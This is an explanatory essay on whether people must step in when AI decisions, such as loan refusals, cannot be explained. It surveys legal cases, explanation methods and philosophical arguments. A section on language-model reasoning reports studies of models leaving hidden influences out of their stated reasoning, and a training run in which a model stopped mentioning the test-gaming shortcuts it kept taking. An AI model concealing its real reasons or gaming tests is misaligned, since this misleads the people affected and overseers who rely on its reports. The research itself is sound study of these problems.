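# Whether human intervention should be required whenever an AI decision cannot be explained

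## The proposed rule and its variants

Some lawmakers and philosophers propose that a person must intervene whenever nobody can explain a high-stakes decision made by artificial intelligence (AI). Banks, hospitals, courts, employers and welfare offices use AI to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a member of staff then signs. Some of these systems are so complex, or their makers guard them so closely, that the organisation using one cannot say why it produced a particular result. For example, a bank's model might refuse a loan to a woman with a steady income. The staff can list the data that went in and confirm the result, but they cannot tell her what in the data led to the refusal. Under the proposed rule, a person would have to intervene rather than simply let the refusal stand.

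German regulators have handled cases that come close. The news agency dpa (2024) reported in *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* that Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its automated system rejected a customer's credit card application and the bank would not give comprehensible reasons. According to the law firm MTR Legal, the customer had a high regular income and a good credit rating, and the bank answered his enquiry with general information about its scoring procedure. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI (2025), announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose algorithms had rejected card applications from several creditworthy customers, and which had not properly answered when they asked why. Both authorities punished a failure to give reasons. The loan applicant's problem is slightly different,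 since a bank may know why its model refused someone and not say, though a customer would find it hard to tell whether the bank knew.

### The terms of the rule

A system like the bank's is usually called a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because the process is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Complexity is the better-known cause. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by a House of Lords select committee, says that deep learning systems pass information through so many layers of processing that even their developers cannot always be sure which factors led to a given result.

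Secrecy can prevent a lender from explaining a decision when another company built the model. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a finding by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. They found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of those firms' high-materiality systems, roughly those with the most at stake. *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* (Finextra) reports that in an earlier survey by the same two bodies, from November 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. An engineer at the supplier might be able to work out why the model refused a loan. If "nobody can explain" is read literally, the rule would then not apply, even though this would not help the applicant. The sensible reading is that the people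 who answer for the decision cannot explain it.

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules. A lender could refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year and anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income. A clerk could apply these rules by hand, and the reason for a refusal is whichever rule the applicant failed. However, when the research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in mid-2026, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, and 10% said that AI already made credit or risk decisions autonomously at scale in their banks. EconoTimes (2026) reported the survey, which the software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored, in *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*.

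A high-stakes decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as a decision about credit, liberty, work, benefits or medical care. This definition follows European data protection law. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), quoted that law's example of an online credit application refused without any human intervention. In that case, a bank had refused a loan after drawing on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Law360, in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision where a bank draws strongly on it, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A rule that covered only fully automated decisions would miss many high-stakes ones. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the House of Lords committee that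 few highly significant decisions are fully automated and that AI often serves as decision support, for example in detecting child abuse.

### Four responses to a missing explanation

An intervention can take several forms, and the loan applicant fares differently under each.

The most drastic variant is never to deploy the system. A loan officer or an interpretable model then decides the woman's application, and in principle the bank can tell her why, though she may still be refused. If this variant harms anyone, it harms the applicants whom the black box would have judged correctly and the replacement gets wrong, and nobody can identify them.

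A bank can also keep the system but withhold an output, which means giving it no effect, whether or not another decision replaces it. The result depends almost entirely on what happens by default. A withheld refusal no longer counts against a loan applicant, but until the bank makes another decision, she still doesn't have the money. People who already receive a benefit are much better off, because if a model recommends stopping someone's disability payments and the agency withholds the recommendation, the payments continue.

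The most thorough way to give the applicant a decision is for a person to decide afresh. A loan officer sets the model's answer aside and works through the application from the beginning. If the officer grants a loan the model refused, the officer has overridden the output, which means replacing it with a different human decision. Whether the loan is granted or refused, the applicant now has someone to ask for reasons. Deciding afresh demands more of the officer than withholding the output does, because the officer must be able to do the job well. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that correcting a machine's work takes a person as capable as the machine at the task, while someone who aborts the task need only recognise an error. Stopping an unexplained decision takes even less skill, since the officer need only notice that nobody has a reason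 for it.

Human-in-the-loop review requires less of the bank. A person must approve or change the AI output before it takes effect, so the officer starts from the model's refusal instead of a blank form. Its value to the applicant depends partly on what the officer is free to do. Chiodo and colleagues sort such arrangements by how far the person can affect the result, using a route planner as their example. The driver may only be able to accept or reject a single route, may choose from several at the end, or may take part throughout, from deciding when to travel to how many stops to make. By the same logic, a loan officer whose only power is to stop a refusal cannot grant the loan. Chiodo and colleagues also argue that when person and machine work together throughout, one large black box becomes several smaller ones, because each question to the person gives some information about what the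 machine is doing at that point. But the officer reviewing a refused loan receives a finished decision, and sees as little of how the model reached it as the applicant does. If the officer approves the refusal, the applicant receives a letter signed by a person that still gives no reason.

### Judging the system or judging the output

The rule also has to specify what triggers human intervention. A regulator or the bank can judge the whole system unexplainable before it handles any applications, or the bank can use the system and bring in a person only when a particular output turns out to have no explanation. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, made a similar distinction for the House of Lords committee, between a decision process that people can explain before they use the AI and one that they can discover only afterwards, by testing how the AI performs in the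 same circumstances. Reed was willing to go without an explanation in advance where the benefits to society are large and compensation can make good any loss. He warned that demanding one for every decision would limit a system's capacity to learn from its mistakes. He wanted transparency where fundamental rights are at risk.

The choice of trigger determines whom the rule affects. A judgement in advance covers every applicant, including those the model would have approved and those whose refusals the bank could have explained tolerably well afterwards, for example by rerunning the application with a higher income and showing that the answer changes. If each output is judged separately, the rule covers only applicants whose refusals are unexplained, but somebody has to notice that the explanation is missing. In Berlin the customer asked, and British law in 2018 also relied on the person affected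 to act. According to the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), where the law required a fully automated decision, the organisation had to tell the person, who then had 21 days to ask it to reconsider or to retake the decision with human intervention. An applicant who goes to another bank without asking does not trigger a review under this kind of rule.

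Refusing to deploy a system makes sense only if its decisions are judged unexplainable in advance. The other responses make sense whether that judgement is made in advance or about an individual decision afterwards. A bank that knows from the start that its model is a black box could still use it and send every rejection to a loan officer. Read literally, the rule would require the bank to send every approval too, since approving a loan that the borrower cannot repay is also serious, and the approval may be just as hard to explain.

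### The House of Lords committee and the government's answer

The Lords committee took the strict side of both choices. It considered it "not acceptable to deploy" an AI system that "could have a substantial impact on an individual's life" unless the system can produce "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Under this version, nobody has to intervene because the unexplainable system is never used, and loan officers or simpler software carry on as before. The committee recognised that deep neural networks, the models behind deep learning, could not yet meet its standard, and accepted that the ban might delay their use for particular purposes until alternative solutions appeared.

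The committee was blunter about accuracy in a separate recommendation on safety-critical settings, where it wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent forms of AI, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". It attached no such phrase to the general ban on deployment, but enforcing that ban would also sacrifice accuracy wherever the black box is the better predictor.

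Its witnesses had disagreed. Some thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-making, which can itself seem illogical or impenetrable. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia said that people already use systems every day that are too complex to understand as a whole, and that the answer is to break them into parts and test whether each part does what it should. A group from the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical AI systems that pass a set of standardised tests, regardless of how they work internally. Other witnesses named fields where they thought a high degree of intelligibility was necessary, including personal loans, healthcare, the courts and weapons.

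The government replied in June 2018 and did not take up the ban. It wrote that transparency was important, but that too much emphasis on it could deter the development of AI and that it could be prohibitively difficult for deep learning, so ministers would have to weigh it against the benefits. The health department objected that the recommendation was too broad. Many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and the government feared that patients could lose access to an important part of their care. The department preferred techniques that "mitigate or bypass the black box problem", such as counterfactuals, which show how the inputs would have to differ to change the output, and explanations of how much weight an algorithm gives to each input.

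The department may have conceded more than it seemed to by stating that preference. The committee never defined a full and satisfactory explanation. If a counterfactual is enough, many deep learning systems could pass and the ban would have little effect, but if it is not, the ban would cover much of what the health department wanted to use. The committee and the department did not settle this. In the Lords debate that November, the committee's chair, Lord Clement-Jones, called the government's response to the recommendations as a whole "a mixed scorecard" and regretted that the health department had given "only qualified acceptance" of the need for transparency, according to Hansard (2018), the record of parliamentary debates. The minister, Lord Henley, speaking of AI regulation in general, recalled the early law that required a man with a red flag in front of every motor car.

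### Catching errors and giving usable reasons

People who favour the rule want it to help catch errors. A model may refuse a loan because of an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, and the mistake is hard to find when no one can see how the model reached its decision. Supporters also want to give the applicant reasons she can use to contest the refusal and have someone reconsider it, or to change whatever led to it. On this second aim, the statistician David Spiegelhalter told a House of Lords committee that people have to be able to get the information, understand it to some extent and criticise it.

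Both were at stake in the Hamburg case, since the customers had good credit but received poor answers. But suppose the bank was right to refuse the woman's loan because she would not have managed the repayments. An officer who checks the file and agrees with the model has done all that catching errors requires, but the woman still does not know what to change. The Edinburgh group's standardised tests have the same limit, since they might show that a model makes fewer mistakes than the bank's staff without answering her question. An interpretable model lets the bank tell every applicant exactly which rule she failed, but it may turn down more people who would have repaid.

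European law treats human intervention and explanation as separate safeguards. The passage quoted by the CJEU (2023) lists both among the protections for someone facing an automated decision, along with a chance to express a view and the right to challenge the result. After the Berlin fine, the city's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that "those affected must be able to understand the automated decision," as quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Her Hamburg counterpart, Thomas Fuchs, similarly said that an organisation that lets software decide about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly. Neither statement requires a loan officer to take over the decision. A bank could satisfy both commissioners with a letter that named what had actually produced the refusal.

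## What makes an AI decision unexplainable

To write a letter that gives the real reason for a refusal, a bank has to know that reason and put it in terms the applicant can use. It can fail to do this in at least five ways. People call the decision "unexplainable" in every case, although fixing one kind of failure often doesn't help with the others.

### Five meanings of "unexplainable"

Sometimes an AI decision goes unexplained because the system's workings are kept secret. For example, a supplier may refuse to share what it knows about its credit model. In that case, a better contract or a court order would get the applicant the reason for the decision.

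Complexity is harder to fix, because a bank could publish every number in a large neural network and still be unable to say why the model refused one woman's loan.

Banks can deal with complexity by running a second program that produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output made after the event. This explanation may sound plausible without being faithful, meaning that it may not name what actually produced the output. If a letter gives an applicant's income as the reason for a decision that was really based on her postcode, she may be worse off than with no letter, since she could spend a year raising her income without changing the outcome.

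Even a faithful explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports the objection that reading counterfactual explanations correctly takes statistical training and knowledge of the field, which most people lack. Specialists can also have trouble interpreting explanations. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that highlight the part of a medical image that mattered most to the output. A doctor may see a kidney in the highlighted area but cannot tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else there. Cinà, Röber and colleagues think explanations based on health records are easier to interpret, because a patient's glucose level, for example, already means something to a clinician.

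Finally, an explanation can be faithful and clear but leave out why the cause is a good ground for the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the example of an applicant refused credit because she lives in a neighbourhood where many people default. She knows the cause, but nobody has told her why her neighbours' debts should count against her. Similarly, in medicine, the cost of a patient's care may be a poor measure of how much care the patient needs, as Huang and Grote point out. If a model used past spending to decide who gets extra help, it could wrongly turn down a patient who had spent little because he could not afford to see a doctor, even if the explanation correctly identified low spending as the cause.

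An auditor looking for errors can work with an explanation that no applicant could understand, as long as it accurately reflects how the AI reached its decision. The applicant also needs to be able to understand it, and if she thinks the reason for the decision is unfair, she will want someone to defend that reason.

### How the main methods work

Three methods produce many of the post-hoc explanations in use. All of them can work by changing a model's inputs and recording what happens to the output, so a bank can use them on a model whose internals it cannot inspect.

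Shapley-value attribution divides an output among the features, meaning the separate pieces of information about the applicant. It borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are features such as income, and the winnings are the gap between the model's score for this applicant and its score when it has no information about her. The best-known version is called SHAP. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, N is the set of all d features and v(S) stands for the prediction when the model has only the features in a group S. The share of feature i is then

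$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes.

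Suppose that a bank's model uses only income and credit history. For one applicant its approval score is 0.5 with neither feature known, 0.4 with income only, 0.2 with credit history only and 0.3 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 to 0.4, or −0.1 | 0.4 to 0.3, or −0.1 |
| Credit history first | 0.2 to 0.3, or +0.1 | 0.5 to 0.2, or −0.3 |
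| Average | 0 | −0.2 |

The two averages add up to −0.2, the full change from 0.5 to 0.3. Income's average is zero because a loss and an equal gain cancel out, even though the model uses her income in both cases. Without her credit history, the applicant's income lowers the score, perhaps because it is a little below average. Combined with her poor credit history, it raises the score, perhaps because a steady wage makes old debts less worrying. A letter based on these figures would name only her credit history, and she might reasonably conclude that taking a worse-paid job would not hurt her application. An auditor could make a more serious mistake by seeing the same zero next to a feature the bank has no right to use, such as religion, and concluding that the model ignores it.

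The scores depend on a choice that the applicant never sees. A model normally needs a value for income, so someone must decide what to enter when income is treated as unknown. Sarpong and Commey describe two common methods. The first uses the incomes of applicants in general, and the second uses only the incomes of people who share the features already known. The two methods give the same scores only when the features are independent, and income and credit history rarely are. If a model ignores income altogether, the first method gives income a score of exactly zero, but the second can attribute much of a rejection to it, because a low income makes a poor credit history more likely. Both results are arithmetically correct, but only the second leads to a letter that mentions income.

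A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the bank's model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They are only as good as the formula's approximation of the model, and someone has to decide which copies count as close. Because the program generates the copies at random, a second run on the same application can give a different explanation. In a comparison on the same cases, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as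 much as SHAP's from one run to the next.

Counterfactual explanations, which the British health department favoured, describe a change that would have led to a different decision instead of dividing up the score. For example, the applicant might be told that the bank would have approved the loan if she had earned $5,000 more. According to Huang and Grote, an algorithm often searches for a version of the application that changes the output while staying as similar to the original as possible. The applicant can understand the result, but it depends on how similarity is measured, and people can reasonably disagree about whether $5,000 of income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. Different measures may produce different explanations, all of which may be true. A counterfactual also leaves out anything that counted against her but did not need to change.

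### How far the methods disagree

In 2022, researchers compared six attribution methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order of importance and 0 means no relation. They do not expect better software to remove this disagreement. Another earlier result is a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and they consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct.

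*GRANITE* (2026) cites earlier work that traces such conflicts to two main sources, both of which appear in the loan example. Methods differ in how they treat features that work together, as income and credit history do when income's effect changes direction. They also differ in how they treat correlated features.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a credit-risk model and used each to rank the model's features by their average importance over a set of test cases. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but their agreement on the order was only 0.43, too weak to rule out chance. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are for the model as a whole, and the methods may disagree more or less on individual cases. But the order matters a great deal because a refusal letter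 has room for only a few reasons.

Some explanation methods are better than others, though. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) built a new predictor from each method's explanations and measured how closely it reproduced the original model. Of the four methods tested, SHAP came first and LIME last, with a gap of 0.258 in R², where 1 is a perfect match. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) is more encouraging about both. It compared pairs of models that were about equally accurate and checked whether the explanations correctly reflected how each model responded to changed features. Around 14% of the pairs failed with either method, and the paper concluded that both usually identify the top features correctly. A bank could use explanations this reliable to check its model in bulk, but an applicant cannot know whether her explanation is one of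 the failures.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method the same and varied the model. In 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets, 35.4% of the pairs of models that made the same predictions had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. In the paper's example, two models rate the same defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for one and age for the other. Both explanations could be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But it is hard to see why either explanation should justify the decision if the court could just as easily have bought the other model and given the defendant a different reason.

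### Reasons written by language models

A large language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, so a bank that used one to assess loans could always give an explanation. Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. That text is itself an output and may leave out things that affected the result, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

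Researchers often test this by planting hints. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version, which starts with questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The researchers then count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where it switches to the wrong answer. The switch is good evidence that the hint made a difference, so reasoning that does not mention it leaves out something important.

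*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an openly available reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's working notes but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. Anyone who read only the answer would have missed the influence about two-thirds of the time. A bank that kept the notes would find the hint much more often, but the study counted keyword references, and notes can mention a hint without making clear that the answer depended on it.

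The scores also depend on which judge assigns them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%. If a regulator set a pass mark of 75%, the choice of judge would determine whether the models passed.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on applications for loans, jobs and university places. It changed one detail at a time to find details that shifted the decisions but were seldom cited in the models' reasoning. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning for the refusal presented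 the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern, while the reasoning for the approval treated it as outweighed by good credit. Either explanation would seem sensible on its own. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often, again usually without citing the tone. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed these effects, though they are small and newer models may behave differently.

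Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during the run, while the use of shortcut-related vocabulary fell by 61%. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

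A bank could do the same thing without meaning to. If it trained a model to write refusal letters that regulators found acceptable, and penalised it for mentioning postcodes, the model might stop mentioning them but still use them in its decisions. A rule that accepted any respectable-looking explanation would give banks a reason to train models this way.

Written reasoning may also cover less of what future models do. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a blog post from September 2026, relays a press report that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make written reasoning less faithful. According to the report, the problem had not yet appeared in practice in the company's Astra model.

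### Where to set the trigger

All this makes it hard to define when the rule applies. It would never apply if any generated account counted as an explanation, because a language model can produce an account of any decision. If only a full account of the mechanism counts, the rule applies to almost every modern system, including those whose decisions the staff could explain well enough for most purposes.

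*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how American credit law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state the principal reasons. For credit-scoring systems, those reasons must relate "only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave a principal reason out. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the decision, but it need not describe the whole mechanism. This test suits a scorecard, which awards points for each factor, because the lender can look the points up.

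Even with a scorecard, the principal reason can depend on the comparison. The official guidance gives two example methods. A lender can report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. If people who barely pass average 30 and 45, she is 10 points behind on income and 15 behind on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. If all applicants average 45 and 50, she is 25 points behind on income and 20 behind on credit history, so income is the main reason. A letter with space for both reasons avoids the problem, but it would recur with a scorecard that has dozens of factors.

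A black-box model has no points to look up, so lenders may instead use Shapley values, which give each detail about an applicant a share of the result. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a version that compares a refused applicant with real people who passed, swapping in their details one group at a time. The paper warns that the shares can add up correctly even when the comparison group is poorly chosen. An explanation that names only a group of details can also be too vague. If the reason given is the applicant's credit cards, the cause might be a high balance, which she can pay off, a low limit, which the lender sets, or how much of the limit she uses.

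Another option is to treat an output as explained when several methods identify the same main factor. A bank could check this automatically for every refusal, and Thackshanaramana proposes a score for predicting which outputs will get stable explanations. But agreement may not show that an explanation is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models on one dataset, across practically every input, and the paper did not treat this as evidence that the feature was right. Disagreement is not conclusive either, since the methods often measure different things, so staff could end up reviewing many refusals that had nothing wrong with them.

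A more direct test is to change the facts the letter gives as reasons and run the application again. If the letter gives income as the reason and the model still refuses the woman when her income is much higher, the letter is wrong or incomplete. The bank can do this without seeing inside the model, but it must change all the stated reasons together. Under the simple lending rules described earlier, a person who had missed two payments and whose repayments would exceed a third of income would still be refused after fixing only one of these problems, even though a letter naming both would be faithful.

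That test shows whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the refusal, but it cannot show whether the letter left something out. Checking for omissions requires changing things the letter does not mention, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Their procedure found 85% of the secret biases they planted in a model to test it, but it can only find factors that a person or the language model used to generate candidates suggests. Their cut-off for disclosure was also lenient for this purpose. They counted a factor as disclosed if the reasoning cited it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions, so a factor could pass even if most of the applicants it affected were never told about it.

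Looking for omitted factors took between 766 and 2,500 applications for each factor, so a bank would have to do it before using the system and repeat it from time to time. Rerunning an application with the stated reasons changed takes little enough work to do for every refusal, and it would be reasonable to bring in a loan officer when the reasons fail that test. Neither test would help the applicant from the neighbourhood with many defaults, because a letter that gave her address as the reason could pass both. Someone would still have to decide whether a bank may refuse people on that ground.

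## The argument for requiring a person to step in

If somebody has to judge whether an address is a fair ground for refusing a loan, it can seem natural for the same person to judge the application too. The argument for the rule has five premises:

1. Organisations owe people reasons they can use for high-stakes decisions about them.
2. An output that nobody can explain supplies no such reasons.
3. Without reasons, people cannot catch some of a model's errors.
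4. A person who steps in can supply the reasons or catch the errors.
5. The benefit is worth the cost.

Therefore, a person must step in whenever nobody can explain a high-stakes decision.

Someone could accept all five premises and still object to the word "must". A bank might be able to give applicants reasons by switching to an interpretable model, or catch errors by testing its current one, without needing an officer for either job. The "or" in the fourth premise also matters, because an officer may be able to catch errors but not give reasons.

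### Why organisations might owe people reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) gives an influential defence of the first premise in *The Right to Explanation*. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is arrested and eventually executed without learning the charge. He could not have avoided punishment by obeying the rules, because he does not know them, and he cannot show that he is innocent. In her milder, real-life example, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to evaluate its schoolteachers, and some of those who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why.

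Vredenburgh says that people in this position lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to those in charge and pursue them under the institution's rules. It includes planning ahead, holding decision-makers to account for mistakes, and having a say in the rules. The first two depend on each other, since it makes little sense for a woman to spend three years improving her credit record if she cannot correct a bank that misreads it. Vredenburgh thinks the interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to support a right when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.

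She also has to show that the right is affordable. An explanation simple enough for most people to understand may leave out what mattered, while one tailored to each person could cost organisations too much. She proposes that organisations owe people a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, plus free experts to help them use it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants lost the caseworkers who used to tell them which document was missing. The experts would give people in that position someone to call again.

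A general description of how a program works can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government sent people welfare debt notices based on a program that spread their yearly income evenly over the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see why their notices were wrong without having each notice explained to them.

Vredenburgh's right therefore differs considerably from the rule. A bank could let a black box decide every application and still respect the right, as long as a simpler account of how it decides was accurate enough. She accepts that some systems may be too complex for such an account. She would rule out such a system if it distributes harms, or things people are entitled to, and people have no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, she would accept a more abstract explanation, and the free expert could even be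 another AI system. She would ban some black boxes and provide caseworkers for many people, but she does not require an officer to review each unexplained refusal.

Critics think even a right to an explanation asks too much. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote describe a related complaint that it would demand far more openness from algorithms than anyone expects from service industries or public policy. Another critic they discuss doubts that explanations of algorithms reliably identify what made the difference to a decision.

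Part of this is compatible with Vredenburgh's view. She says that a detailed explanation matters less where lenders use many different scoring models, because an applicant refused by one can try another, and that giving people more routes to a good is sometimes better than giving them more advice about the only route. The first premise is most convincing where a person has nowhere else to go, as with a court or a welfare office. Another defence does not depend on what any one applicant needs. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the public must be able to know about and challenge how governing power is used, which opaque systems may make impossible.

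### Explanations and evidence

The second premise is that an unexplainable output gives people nothing they can use. Research from 2026 casts doubt on this, at least for people who want to contest a decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common explanation methods, including LIME and counterfactuals, do not give a loan applicant enough to show that she was wrongly refused, even if her intuitions about lending are sound. Suppose that, according to LIME, asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That seems backwards, and it may well reveal a mistake in the model. But the mistake might affect only people slightly different from her, so her own refusal could still be correct. The explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, as most models do.

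They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is an error in the data, such as someone else's debt on an applicant's record. To use it, the applicant needs to see the data the bank holds on her and find out what the model would have decided with the correct entry. Another is relevant information the model never considered, as when a student accused of cheating produces early drafts of the essay.

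The remaining kind is disagreement among models that are equally good. Suppose a bank could have ended up with any of 100 models, all trained in the same way on the same data apart from details such as random starting values. Of these, 70 refuse the woman and 30 approve her. If the bank's information about her justifies a refusal, 30 of the models are wrong, and if it justifies an approval, 70 are. More generally, if a share *q* of the models refuses her, the chance that a model picked at random gets her case wrong is

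$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(q,\ 1-q)$$

Here that is at least 30%. The figure measures how risky it was to let one model decide her case. It is not the chance that the bank was wrong to refuse her, because if refusing her is justified, all 70 refusals are right. But she can fairly ask why the bank should treat the answer as settled when random variation in training could have reversed it.

Producing this evidence doesn't require explaining the model. An applicant can have everything they need to contest a refusal that nobody can explain, and can have none of it even when the refusal is well explained. Freiesleben and colleagues add that where a decision-maker cannot give people enough support to contest a decision, automating it at all may be questionable. This is close to the rule, but it would apply when evidence is missing rather than when an explanation is.

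*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines the same distinction in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least some access to evidence, such as the system's outputs or comparable cases, and 1 of the 11 where they had none. How well the organisation had explained its decision made no visible difference. Among challengers with evidence, between 92% and 94% won whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

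An American regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software was filtering out people over 55. The software's outputs across many applicants revealed the pattern. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had no such evidence. He could not check the risk score that influenced his sentence or compare it with other people's, and in 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld its use.

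Stewart acknowledges that these figures cannot show that having evidence causes challengers to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. The coding may also exaggerate the link. Stewart classified all the cases alone, and in borderline ones counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Someone who can do that already has a better case than someone who can only say that the system is biased.

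The sample also leaves out people who never challenged a decision, and Vredenburgh thinks explanations matter most for them. She describes Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family, and unless someone tells them what the test is meant to show about a worker, they have little reason to suspect that it doesn't show it. An explanation may therefore be most useful before a dispute, when it can help people see that they have grounds for a challenge, while evidence is more useful once the dispute has started.

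Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote, and Stewart all recommend letting people test changes on the model themselves. Huang and Grote point out that the usual counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and would let applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Stewart suggests a limit of 50 and gives the example of a 58-year-old woman whom a hiring program rejects with a score of 0.42. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. A person would still hear her appeal, but would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

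### The asthma pattern

The best-known support for the third premise comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat more of the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Verma and Gill (2021), in a presentation on the paper, give its AUC as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

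Another model in the project learned readable rules from the same records, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana describes the discovery in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk for the American science association AAAS. The team's doctors said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in a pneumonia patient that hospitals admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them. The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had made their risk look low.

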